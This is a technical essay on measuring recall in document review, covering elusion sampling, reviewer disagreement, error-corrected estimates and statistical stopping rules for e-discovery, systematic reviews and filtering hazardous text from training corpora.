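One of the more suspicious results came from group 6, where the two elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to a request so ambiguous that reviewers could justify marking practically every document in the sample as not relevant. They argue that reviewers generally apply stricter relevance criteria to an elusion sample than they did during the search, consciously or not, because finding fewer relevant documents raises the recall figure.

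### One review, 100% and 64%

Redgrave's comparison of two Relativity products on the opioid documents produced an even larger gap. Its working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum, Nelson and Reiss, June 2026), reports that an elusion sample from the active-learning review contained no responsive documents, so the tool's recall estimate was 100%. A subject-matter expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection without seeing any earlier decisions. The review had found 47 of the 73 documents he coded responsive, which puts recall at 64% (95% confidence interval 52% to 75%). ACEDS quotes the working paper as saying that the two figures "are not contradictory; they answer different questions".

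Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis lets us work out where the other 26 responsive documents went. The software had shown the junior reviewers 71 of the 73 responsive documents, so they had read and rejected 24 of the missing ones. The other two were in the null set, and even a very large elusion sample with perfect labels could have revealed only those two.

Relativity sells both products, and Keeling summarised the study on the company's website in *Results Are In*. Cimplifi, which supplied the junior reviewers, also has an interest. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) calls the company a neutral participant and says that its reviewers did not know they were part of a study, but also advertises its services. Cormack and Grossman accept the 64% despite their objections to the comparison.

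### How often do experts disagree?

All of these comparisons treat the final reviewer as correct. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by their overlap, the number of documents both mark relevant divided by the number at least one marks relevant. In an example from Grossman and Cormack (2011), *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, one reviewer marks four documents relevant and the other marks three, with two in common. Together they mark five different documents, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

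The same article describes an experiment by the information scientist Ellen Voorhees, in which three reviewers judged about 13,000 documents on 49 topics. The overlap between pairs of reviewers was 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that the practical upper limit for a search system was 65% recall at 65% precision, because that is the level at which people agree with one another. Cormack and Grossman collect other results for professional reviewers, in which the overlap ranges from 16% to 35%. For the opioid documents, the overlap between the expert and the junior reviewers was 32%. When one state archivist judged the same documents twice, the two sets of judgments overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category.

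Plain percentage agreement looks much better because most documents in most collections are irrelevant, and reviewers easily agree on those. If two reviewers each mark 2% of a collection relevant but choose entirely different documents, they still agree on the other 96%. In the Irish project, pairs of barristers agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both read.

The barristers' disagreements were not mostly about borderline cases, either. In one request group, pairs of barristers grading documents on a four-point scale were two or more steps apart on a fifth of them. Individual reviewers' judgments also drifted. In another group, three of four barristers stopped when only 3% of the documents in their latest batches seemed relevant to them, while the fourth was still marking 86% as relevant after the others had finished. Everyone's briefing notes contained the correct criteria throughout.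 Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of the work and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack conclude that 65% recall is a good result when an independent expert measures it. An expert who read the entire collection would score roughly the same if a second expert judged the results. They suggest that a majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. A recall of 95% may therefore mean either that the search was excellent or that the people who trained it also judged the results. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) state that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance judgments are independent of the review. Even then, they consider recall most useful for comparing methods.

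That argument is strongest for vague requests. Some categories seem much easier to judge consistently, since the archivist's overlap was 81% in one category and the barristers' agreement was 97% in one request group. For a forget set, experts would first have to agree on what counts as hazardous.

An expert can also change his own judgment of what is responsive. After the blind review, Redgrave showed its expert 151 documents that he had coded not responsive and the language model had selected, along with the model's reasons. He changed his mind about ten. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that, by the expert's own later judgment, he had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Redgrave did not ask him to reconsider any document he had coded responsive, and no second expert checked whether the ten changes were corrections or mistakes prompted by the model's reasons.

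### Language models as reviewers

The language model's labels for the opioid documents matched the expert's about as well as trained people's labels did. At the broad setting that gave 88% recall, its overlap with the expert was 28%, compared with 32% for the junior reviewers. At a stricter setting, which excluded documents the model labeled marginal, the overlap was 42%. Precision at the broad setting was 29%, so about seven in ten of the documents the model selected were irrelevant in the expert's view, compared with six in ten for the human team. According to Keeling, the model took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the 24-person human team worked 1,123 hours in total.

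Other tests from 2026 are smaller. *Every Record or Rank and Stop* used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to screen all 1,268 records in four medical reviews and reports 100% recall. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes how DecoverAI, an e-discovery vendor, compared nine models. The most expensive model came second to last. The cheapest cost one sixty-eighth as much and finished 0.075 behind the leader on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. With only 100 documents, small differences between models may be due to chance.

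When a model labels every document, everything it rejects goes into the null set, so a person who reads an elusion sample from that set can find relevant documents the model missed. But if people then review the documents the model selected, the sample again excludes any relevant ones they wrongly reject. Adding such a human check lowered the language model's recall in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis.

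### Correcting for wrong labels

If a team knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct an estimated rate. Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the fraction of relevant documents that the reviewer marks relevant, and specificity is the fraction of irrelevant documents that the reviewer marks irrelevant. The apparent rate, meaning the fraction of documents that the reviewer marks relevant, is made up of correct marks and false alarms:

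apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a null set holds 100,000 documents and 100 of them are relevant, so true elusion is 0.1%. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads them all. The reviewer correctly marks 80 documents as relevant and wrongly marks another 999, which is 1% of the 99,900 irrelevant ones. That makes 1,079 documents, for an estimated elusion of about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. If the search had found 900 relevant documents, true recall would be 90%, but the estimate would be 900 / (900 + 1,079), or 45%.

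Reviewer mistakes can thus make a review look worse or better than it is. A reviewer who expects to find nothing relevant raises few false alarms but also overlooks relevant documents. If the reviewer had 50% sensitivity and raised no false alarms, the same search would appear to have missed 50 documents instead of 100, and estimated recall would be about 95%.

The formula recovers the right answer from the first reviewer's results:

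(0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.1%

But this works only if the team knows the specificity almost exactly. If the team believed it was 99.1%, the formula would give 0.23%, more than twice the true elusion. At 98.9%, the formula would give a negative number. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the team would need about 38,000 documents already known to be irrelevant. With an elusion sample of 3,000 documents, ordinary sampling error would also give the corrected figure a margin of about half a percentage point, five times the true elusion.

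False alarms take less work to correct, because an expert only has to reread the documents that the first reviewer marked relevant, which would be about 32 in a sample of 3,000. But the expert would not see the relevant documents that the first reviewer had rejected. Finding those would mean rereading the other 2,968.

The problem gets worse as relevant documents become rarer. If true elusion were 0.001%, the same reviewer would report about 1.0%, close to the 1.1% reported when relevant documents were a hundred times as common. Hazardous documents may be that rare in a training corpus, where an estimate from uncorrected labels would reflect the reviewer's false-alarm rate more than the number of hazardous documents.

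The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every set of documents. If the expert's coding of the opioid documents is correct, the junior reviewers had a sensitivity of about 66% and a specificity of about 92%. At that specificity, they would have marked about 8% of a wholly irrelevant null set as responsive, but reviewers found no responsive documents in the elusion sample. Obviously irrelevant documents may be easier to label than those a classifier has ranked highly, or the people who read the elusion sample may have known what answer to expect. Either way, a specificity measured on one set would have given the wrong correction for the other.

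### Errors that the search and the check share

The correction fails altogether when the checker misses the same documents that the search missed. In the STAIRS study, the paralegals had trouble finding documents that called a device an "air truck". A reviewer who did not know the name might reject such a document even after reading it.

Suppose a search has found 9,000 relevant documents and missed 1,000, which remain in a null set of 100,000. Of the missed documents, 900 use wording that neither the classifier nor the checker recognises. The checker reads the whole null set, raises no false alarms and finds 80 of the other 100. Earlier tests had put the checker's sensitivity at 80%, so dividing 80 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 100 relevant documents in the null set. Estimated recall is then 9,000 / 9,100, or 99%, when true recall is 90%.

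The checker's sensitivity on this null set was 8%, because the search had already removed most of the documents that were easy to recognise. The team can't measure this sensitivity by testing the checker on documents already known to be relevant, since those are documents somebody was able to recognise. Blinding the checker to how others coded a document doesn't help either, because it doesn't help the checker understand the wording. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

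Shared errors are likely when the same people train a classifier and then check its results, or when one language model both selects the documents and labels the validation sample. Redgrave's second look had a related weakness, because the expert reconsidered documents that he had rejected and the model had selected, but not those that both had rejected.

A team can reduce the problem by searching again with a different method to find relevant documents that the first search missed. In the Irish project, the barristers used one tool to mark as relevant many documents they had never seen while using the other. But the same barristers judged the results of both searches, so any misunderstanding they had about relevance would have affected both.

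### Why the recalls of successive stages multiply

Each stage of a review can only keep documents that the earlier stages passed on, so the stages' recalls multiply. In the active-learning review of the opioid documents, the software showed the reviewers 97% of the responsive documents in the expert's sample and they kept 66% of those, which gives the overall recall of 64%.

Multiplying the recall of each stage gives the exact end-to-end recall only when each stage is measured on the documents that reach it. If a team tests two stages separately on the whole collection and each has a recall of 80%, end-to-end recall can range from 60%, if the stages miss entirely different documents, to 80%, if they miss the same ones. Shared errors therefore do less harm between two stages of a search than between a search and its check.

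Each stage needs higher recall than the overall target. For three stages with equal recall to reach 75% overall, each needs about 91%, and to reach 95%, each needs about 98.3%. The same applies to a training-data filter that runs a keyword list before a classifier. If the developer draws the validation sample only from documents that matched a keyword, the estimate measures the classifier's recall on those documents and leaves out every hazardous document that the keyword list missed.

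## When may a search stop?

A one-phase review has no natural end because the classifier can always supply another batch of documents. The team has to decide when the next batch isn't worth reading. Stopping too early leaves relevant documents behind, while stopping too late means paying people to read documents that are nearly all irrelevant.

A heuristic rule bases the decision to stop on patterns in the review itself, such as a falling yield. It uses only the labels that reviewers have already produced, so it requires no extra reading, but it gives no guarantee about recall. A certification rule requires reviewers to read an additional random sample, and it guarantees at a stated confidence that recall has reached a stated level. Lewis and colleagues examined the earlier rules that were supposed to give such a guarantee and found that only one did.

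Some methods also change how the software picks documents, mixing random picks with top-ranked ones so that the same reviewed documents can be used for both the search and the recall estimate. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) points out that this makes the search less efficient, and that teams using commercial software often can't change how it picks documents.

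### Falling yield, knees and budgets

Many teams stop when recent batches contain few relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack (2016), in *Continuous Active Learning for TAR*, compare this to making popcorn, which is done when the popping has nearly stopped. The barristers in the Irish insurance case stopped after three consecutive batches with fewer than 5% relevant documents. Teams stop at a low yield because finding another relevant document eventually costs more than it is worth. At 5%, reviewers read 20 documents for each relevant one. But a low yield doesn't show how many relevant documents remain. A similar rule is to stop when the classifier gives no unread document more than, say, a 10% chance of being relevant.

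The knee method, which Cormack and Grossman devised, looks for a bend in the discovery curve, a graph of relevant documents found against documents read. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens. The method finds the bend, or knee, and compares the yield before it with the yield after it:

ratio = (relevant found before the knee / documents read before it) / ((relevant found after the knee + 1) / documents read after it)

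The review stops when it has covered at least 1,000 documents and the ratio is high enough. Once the search has found 150 relevant documents, a ratio of 6 is enough. With fewer, the required ratio is 156 minus the number found, because a bend based on a handful of documents may be due to chance. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 relevant documents in their first 2,000 and only 100 in the next 2,000. The ratio is 0.5 / (101 / 2,000), or 9.9, and the review stops.

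The budget method adds a minimum amount of reading to the knee test. The team must read at least 10 × (size of collection) / (relevant documents found) documents. Finding ten relevant documents by random sampling would, on average, require reading no more than this many. In a collection of 100,000, the minimum is 1,000 documents if the search has found 1,000 relevant ones and 10,000 if it has found 100. The review also stops once the team has read 75% of the collection.

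Other rules fix most of the reading in advance. A team may choose a set number of batches, so it knows from the start how much it will read but can't adapt if relevant documents are common or hard to find. The "2399" rule stops after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found. The figure 2,399 is the sample size needed to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, and Yang and colleagues call its popularity in e-discovery an odd fixation.

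Most of these rules depend on how well the classifier ranks the documents. The yield can fall because the relevant documents have run out or because the classifier does not recognise the ones that remain. Grossman and Cormack suggest checks such as reading another 100 or 1,000 documents, trying new search terms, asking the other side for keywords and looking at a random sample. Keywords from the other side seem the most useful for finding documents with unfamiliar wording, because they come from someone who did not train the classifier.

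### How well the heuristic rules work

Yang and colleagues replayed 450 simulated reviews to see where each rule would have stopped. They used about 161,000 news articles and 45 subject categories, with ten different starting documents for each category. The categories ranged from common to rare and from easy to hard for a classifier.

The table gives the typical gap between the recall target and the recall at which a rule stopped, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error. Cost is the total reading divided by the least reading that could have reached the target. If a rule stopped too early, the total includes the further reading needed to reach the target.

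| Rule | Typical error, 70% target | Typical error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 18 points | 17 points | 2.4 times |
| Budget | 18 points | 14 points | 3.4 times |
| 2399 | 26 points | 30 points | 3.4 times |
| No unread document above 10% probability | 33 points | 39 points | 3.6 times |
| First batch with 10% or fewer relevant | 50 points | 63 points | 10.3 times |
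| Same, after three more batches | 35 points | 42 points | 3.6 times |
| QuantCI | 21 points | 14 points | 3.4 times |

A rule can overshoot a 90% recall target by at most 10 points, so a typical error of 14 points or more means that even the best rules in the table stopped some reviews well short of the target. Except for QuantCI, these rules don't use the target, so they would have stopped at the same place whatever it was.

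Yang and colleagues' QuantCI rule does use a recall target. It estimates recall by adding up the classifier's predicted probabilities of relevance for the documents people have read and dividing by the total for the whole collection. The review stops when the lower end of an approximate confidence interval around this estimate reaches the target. For the estimate to be right, the predicted probabilities must match the actual rates of relevance, so that about 30% of the documents given a probability of 30% are relevant. In hard categories, the classifier gave low probabilities to many relevant documents, so the version of the rule without the interval tended to stop too early. The interval reduces that problem, but it is calculated from the same predictions and can't account for relevant documents to which the classifier gives a probability near zero.

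Machine learning can also produce the stopping rule. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam (2025) trained a system by trial and error to decide when to stop, and a single model works for several recall targets. It did well against other methods on six benchmark datasets. It is also a heuristic, because its reliability on a new collection depends on how closely that collection resembles the training collections.

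Random samples were more accurate in a case that Yang and colleagues examined closely, a category containing about 0.2% of the articles. Yang and colleagues stopped the review once the search had found the target share of the relevant documents in a random sample. For every target below 90%, the typical review stopped within one batch of the best possible stopping point. But getting 20 relevant documents into the sample meant reading about 9,400 articles, and getting 50 meant reading about 23,400. Total reading was usually higher than under the heuristic rules, except at the 90% target, where it was similar or lower. Yang and colleagues also warn that checking the same sample after every batch introduces a bias.

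### Why the first passing estimate is too high

Lewis and colleagues demonstrate the bias with a simple collection in which all N documents are relevant and the recall target is 50%. Before the review, the review team draws a random sample of n documents, where n is even. During the review, it tracks how many of the sample documents the search has found, and it stops as soon as that number reaches n/2, because estimated recall is then 50%.

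True recall reaches 50% when people have read N/2 documents. The n sample documents are scattered at random along the reading order and divide it into n + 1 gaps, which have the same average length. The review stops at the end of gap number n/2, so on average it has covered (n/2) / (n + 1) of the collection, which is less than half. The exact expected recall is

1/2 × n / (n + 1) × (N + 1) / N

This is 45.5% with a sample of ten in a large collection, and 49.5% with a sample of 100. It reaches 50% only if the sample is the whole collection.

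The same thing happens when most documents are irrelevant, because recall depends only on the order in which the search finds the relevant ones. If a team stops when it finds the j-th of r relevant sample documents, average recall is about j / (r + 1). For example, with ten relevant sample documents and an 80% target, the team would stop at the eighth and report 80% recall. Average recall would be 8/11, or 73%, and true recall would be below 80% about two times in three.

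*Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013), a study of classifier testing, gives the general explanation. An estimate moves above and below the true value during training, so someone who stops the first time it reaches the target is more likely to stop when it is too high. Bagdouri and colleagues complain that several commercial products make this mistake "(too) easy" by showing the estimate on a graph that updates during training.

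Their solution is to keep the test separate from the search. The team trains the classifier by any method it likes and decides when it has finished. It waits until then to choose a sample size, draw a new random sample and test the classifier once. The team can use biased estimates to guide the training because they don't affect the final test. It may also help to train for longer than seems necessary, because a classifier well above the target can pass with a smaller sample. The drawback is that if the classifier fails, the team has to do more work and label another sample.

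### Repeating a test until it passes

A review fails this test if a null-set sample contains any relevant documents. Teams often then add the sample to the training data, continue the search and test again later. Lewis and colleagues treat this as another form of the same mistake, because the search ends the first time chance produces a favourable sample.

In the earlier collection of 100,000 documents, the search had missed 950 of the 2,000 relevant ones, and elusion was 1%. A sample of 300 from the null set has about a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents. Each failed test finds only about three, so if retraining on those does little to improve the search, the next test has roughly the same chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass is about 22% after five attempts and about 40% after ten. The team would then report a sample of 300 with no relevant documents, although the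 search's recall would still be little more than 50%.

One solution is to set the maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error among them. For ten attempts and an overall error of 5%, each gets 0.5%. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, showing that elusion is below 1% then requires a sample of 528 documents instead of 299, with none of them relevant. Every attempt also needs new documents.

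They describe a more efficient method for a team that is choosing among several cut-off scores. The team first fixes the list of cut-offs and the number of misses it can accept. It tests the lowest cut-off first, which selects the most documents, then tests each higher one in turn until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, however many cut-offs there are. Misses never decrease as the cut-off rises, so the team can end up with an unacceptable cut-off only if it wrongly passes the first unacceptable one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If it started with the highest cut-off and worked down until one passed, each unacceptable cut-off it tested would be another chance of a wrong pass.

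The countdown method avoids repeated tests, but it can stop a search too early or too late. The team estimates from an early random sample how many relevant documents the collection contains, then searches until it has found the target share of that number. In the earlier example with 500,000 documents, the estimate was 10,000 relevant documents, but the sample was consistent with anything from 6,750 to 14,200. With an 80% target, the team would stop at 8,000. If the true total were 14,200, recall would be 56%. If it were 6,750, the team would read the entire collection without reaching 8,000. Lewis and colleagues note that the method can also produce a recall estimate above 100%.

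### Setting the stopping point in advance

The quantile rule of Lewis and colleagues allows a team to watch its sample throughout the review without biasing the result. It has four steps:

1. Choose a recall target t, a confidence level and a number r of relevant sample documents.
2. Before the review starts, read random documents from the whole collection until r of them are relevant.
3. Calculate a number j from t, r and the confidence level.
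4. Search in any way, and stop when the search has found the j-th of the r sample documents.

To choose j, consider the moment when true recall reaches t. Each sample document has a probability t of being among those the search has found by then, so the number found follows a binomial distribution. The review stops too early only if j or more of them have already turned up. For 95% confidence, that must happen no more than 5% of the time, so j is the smallest number for which

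P(0 found) + P(1 found) + … + P(j − 1 found) ≥ 0.95

where the probability of finding exactly k of the r documents is

P(k found) = C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k)

and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r.

For an 80% target and a sample of 14 documents, the chance that the search has already found all 14 when recall reaches 80% is 0.8^14, or 4.4%. The team can stop when the search finds the fourteenth, with 95% confidence that it has met the target. With 13 documents the chance would be 5.5%, above the 5% limit, so 14 is the smallest usable sample. With a sample of 30, the chance of having found 28 or more is also 4.4%, so the team can stop at the twenty-eighth.

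| Relevant documents in sample | Stop when the search has found | May still be missing | Average recall at that point | Random documents to read at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 91% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 23 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 77 | 83% | 45,700 |

Every row guarantees recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Smaller samples give less certain estimates, so the team must find a larger share of the sample before stopping. With 158 documents, for example, the team stops when it has found 85% of the sample. The five points above 80% allow for sampling error.

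Watching the sample introduces no bias, because the team sets j before the review and the calculation accounts for a random stopping point. The rule also does not depend on the search method, so the team can combine a classifier with keyword searches and tips from witnesses, in any order.

Lewis and colleagues also give a version without a confidence level, which requires at most one more sample document than the naive rule. With a sample of ten documents and an 80% target, the team would stop at the ninth instead of the eighth, and average recall would rise from 73% to 82%. But true recall would still be below 80% in more than a third of reviews.

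Lewis and colleagues found only one earlier rule valid, the Target rule, also by Cormack and Grossman. The team finds ten relevant documents by random sampling, hides them from the people doing the search, and stops when the search has found all ten. This is the quantile rule with r and j both equal to 10. Cormack and Grossman proved that it gives at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues show that it actually guarantees about 74%, since 0.74^10 is about 5%, and that nine documents would be enough for 70%.

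The quantile rule also works on a finished ranking. A developer with a hazard classifier could score an entire training corpus and lower the cut-off until j of the r sample documents were above it. Nobody would have to read the selected documents, so going too far would mean only that the developer discarded more harmless text. Lewis and colleagues remark that a party that would prefer to hand over nothing is no happier to hand over 90% of the relevant documents when it owes only 80%, so a litigant may not want to exceed its target.

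### Samples for 95% and 99% recall

The smallest sample for a given target is one in which the search must find every document. The chance that it has already found all r when true recall reaches t is t^r, so for 95% confidence

t^r ≤ 0.05

r ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(t)

For 95% recall, this gives 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 relevant documents. For 99% recall, it gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so it needs 299. (The rule of three gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300.) If the team wants to allow one miss, the samples have to be more than half as large again:

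| Recall target | Relevant documents, none missed | Relevant documents, one missed | Random documents to read at 1% prevalence, none missed | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

A recall target of 99.9% would take 2,995 relevant documents. For a training corpus with 20,000 hazardous documents, the developer could then say with 95% confidence that no more than 20 remained.

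Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also use the numbers 59 and 299, but to count documents from the null set and put a limit on elusion rather than recall. The arithmetic is the same, but at 1% prevalence, collecting 299 relevant documents takes about 100 times as much reading as reviewing 299 documents from the null set.

Drawing the sample is also only part of the work, because the team must keep searching until it has found every document in the sample. With 59 sample documents, recall at that point averages 59/60, or 98.3%, so a team that wants to certify 95% recall usually has to find well over 95% of the relevant documents.

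### Why a larger sample can cost less

Relevant documents become rarer as a search goes on, because the classifier ranks the easy ones first. The last relevant document in a sample to be found may be a misspelt note or a letter about an "air truck", ranked below most of the collection. A larger sample takes more work at the start, but it lets the team stop without finding the most difficult documents.

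Lewis and colleagues measured the trade-off on nine categories of news articles, with 100 random samples of each size, an 80% recall target and 95% confidence. In one category that was hard for the classifier, about 3% of the articles were relevant. With a sample of 14 relevant articles, the worst of the 100 reviews took 152,324 readings, nearly the whole collection of about 161,000 articles. A sample of 129 required the fewest readings in the worst case. People have to read about 4,300 articles to find 129 relevant ones, compared with about 470 to find 14, but the search can then stop with 18 of the 129 still missing. In another category, the worst case took 14 times as many readings with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30.

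A larger sample doesn't always help. A team with 21 sample documents must still find all of them, as with 14, so it has to collect a larger sample and then search further. With 22 it can miss one, and with 30 it can miss two. Sizes from 23 to 29 are worse than 22 because they still allow only one miss.

The smallest sample was best for articles about Algeria. Only 0.24% of the collection was relevant, so finding each relevant document for the sample required reading about 410 irrelevant ones. The classifier then found every relevant article within the first 6,400, so going past the target added little reading. Relevant documents in a training corpus are likely to be similarly rare, but a classifier may not find them as easily.

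### What one wrong label does

Suppose the person who labels the sample marks an irrelevant document as relevant by mistake. A search for relevant documents is unlikely to find it early. If the team must find all 14 sample documents before stopping, it may have to read almost the whole collection to reach this one, though the guarantee still holds. With a sample of 158, the same mistake hardly matters, because the team can stop with 23 sample documents unfound.

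A rule that allows no misses is more fragile with a sample of 59 or 299 than with a sample of 14. If each sample document has a 2% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 25% in a sample of 14, 70% in a sample of 59 and nearly 100% in a sample of 299. Someone would have to check every document in the sample, and the experts might not agree. Allowing a few misses makes the rule less fragile but requires a larger sample.

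Mistakes in the other direction can make a review look better, because a relevant document that the labeller fails to recognise never enters the sample. As with an elusion sample, the harm is greatest when the classifier misses the same documents. Dimm points out that a single borderline document can decide the outcome of a test that accepts a review when a null-set sample contains nothing relevant, since the review passes if the reviewer calls that document irrelevant.

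The guarantee also depends on what counts as found. In a one-phase review, Lewis and colleagues count a document as found once someone has read it, whatever that person decided. In the opioid review, the junior reviewers kept only 66% of the responsive documents they read. At that rate, a certified recall of 80% would mean the party handed over about 53% of the responsive documents. The team could count only documents that reviewers had coded relevant, but then it might never meet the stopping rule, because reading further would not bring back the documents reviewers had already rejected.

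### Stopping when the answer is clear

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes a stopping method with no recall target, for reviews that ask whether a medical test is accurate enough to use. The method updates its estimate of the test's accuracy after each relevant study and stops when the whole confidence interval lies on one side of a chosen threshold. On 135 questions from published reviews, it stopped after finding an average of 31% of the relevant studies for questions about false positives and 42% for questions about sensitivity. Its verdict matched the one from all the studies in 97% and 93% of cases, respectively.

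They ran the older rules on the same questions. A version of the knee method found 91% of the relevant studies and saved 75% of the reading. The Target rule with samples of three and five found 99.9% but saved only 49% and 33%. In theory, a sample of three guarantees only 37% recall at 95% confidence, and a sample of five guarantees 55%. Actual recall was much higher partly because some questions had only five relevant studies, so the sample contained most or all of them.

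*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) extends the idea by weighing the cost of more reading against its value for the decision the search is meant to inform. It criticizes methods that certify recall for leaving out the cost of certification.

These methods suit questions that can be answered from part of the evidence. Once twenty studies have found that a blood test works, a few more are unlikely to change the conclusion. But a litigant has to hand over the documents themselves, and a developer is trying to remove them, so neither can stop just because the documents already found support the same conclusion.

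## How do systematic reviewers judge that they have found enough?

Systematic reviewers traditionally avoid having to decide when to stop by checking every record they find. They search several databases, and two people independently read the title and abstract of each record. They then read only the promising records in full. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual recommended practice. Reviewers do have to decide when to stop if software ranks the records and they want to finish early.

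Review teams miss studies even when they read everything. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* examined nine reviews whose searches of the two main medical databases, MEDLINE and EMBASE, found 256 of the 302 included publications (85%). In one review, the searches missed 14 of 51 publications, although the databases held all 14. Reviewers also miss studies during screening. A single reviewer screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier comparison in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%).

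A stopping rule covers only the records that the database searches returned. If those searches find 85% of the relevant studies and screening finds 95% of those, overall recall is 81%. Nobody can measure the first figure directly without a list of every relevant study, and no such list exists. *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews* explains that researchers use relative recall instead. They treat the studies in published reviews as the full set and calculate what share a search retrieves, so studies that no reviewer found don't count as missed.

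### Where the 95% target comes from

Automated screening usually aims for 95% recall. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (Norman, Leeflang and colleagues, 2019) traces this target to research on screening software that began in 2006. A standard measure in that research is how much reading the software would have saved if reviewers had stopped at 95% recall. Much of the later literature assumed that 95% was both necessary and sufficient to leave a review unchanged, and Norman and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested that assumption.

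*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives a different justification for 95%, that it roughly matches the performance of human reviewers. The median for single screeners fits that, but the range is so wide that "human performance" is hardly a fixed standard. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* points out that the human decisions researchers treat as correct also contain errors from fatigue and over-inclusion.

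Norman and colleagues argue that a 95% recall target can be too low or too high. Any one missed study could change a review's conclusion, so only 100% recall can guarantee the same review. But a review that estimates an average, such as how often a blood test is right, may need only a large enough unbiased sample of the studies. The target also means different things in different reviews, because a team can miss ten of 200 relevant studies and still reach 95%, but can't miss any if there are fewer than 20.

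### Drawing at random from what remains

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) presents a test based on random sampling of the unread records. Reviewers first read some of the records in ranked order, then draw at random from the rest. After each draw, they check whether the results so far would be unlikely if recall were still below the target.

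Let A be the number of relevant records found by ranked reading, N the number of records left at that point and K the unknown number of relevant ones among them. The reviewers draw n records, of which k are relevant. Recall is now (A + k) / (A + K), which is below a target t whenever

K > (A + k) / t − A

Call the smallest whole number that satisfies this K\*. If the remainder held exactly K\* relevant records, the chance of drawing exactly i of them would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

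P(i drawn) = C(K\*, i) × C(N − K\*, n − i) / C(N, n)

The reviewers add up these probabilities from i = 0 to i = k. If the sum is below 5%, they reject the hypothesis that recall is below the target, and stop. They only need to test K\*, because a larger number of remaining relevant records would make finding k or fewer even less likely.

One of the test datasets has 47 relevant records among 5,999. When ranked reading had found 45 of them, recall was just over 95% and 5,029 records remained. Here K\* is 3, since 45 / 0.95 − 45 is 2.4. To rule out three relevant records among the 5,029, the reviewers would have to draw about 3,180 and find none relevant. Two relevant records remained, so a sample that large would probably include at least one. Finding one would raise the required sample to about 3,800, and finding both would raise it to about 4,100.

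In another dataset, with 240 relevant records, the reviewers reached 95% recall with 3,369 records left and had to rule out that 13 of those were relevant. At best, that takes about 690 draws, a fifth of the remainder instead of nearly two thirds. The test therefore takes the least work in large collections with many relevant records.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replayed 100 screenings on each of 21 datasets, with a recall target of 95% and a confidence level of 95%. The random-draw test saved 15% of the reading on average and stopped short of the target in 3.3% of runs. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% but fell short in 39% of runs, and Callaghan and colleagues report that recall was 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs. Estimating the total from an initial random sample fell short in 40% of runs, and its most common saving was zero.

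The reviewers apply the test after every draw, which raises the problem of repeated testing. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not solve this problem formally, but in a simulation of a million samples, the error rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%.

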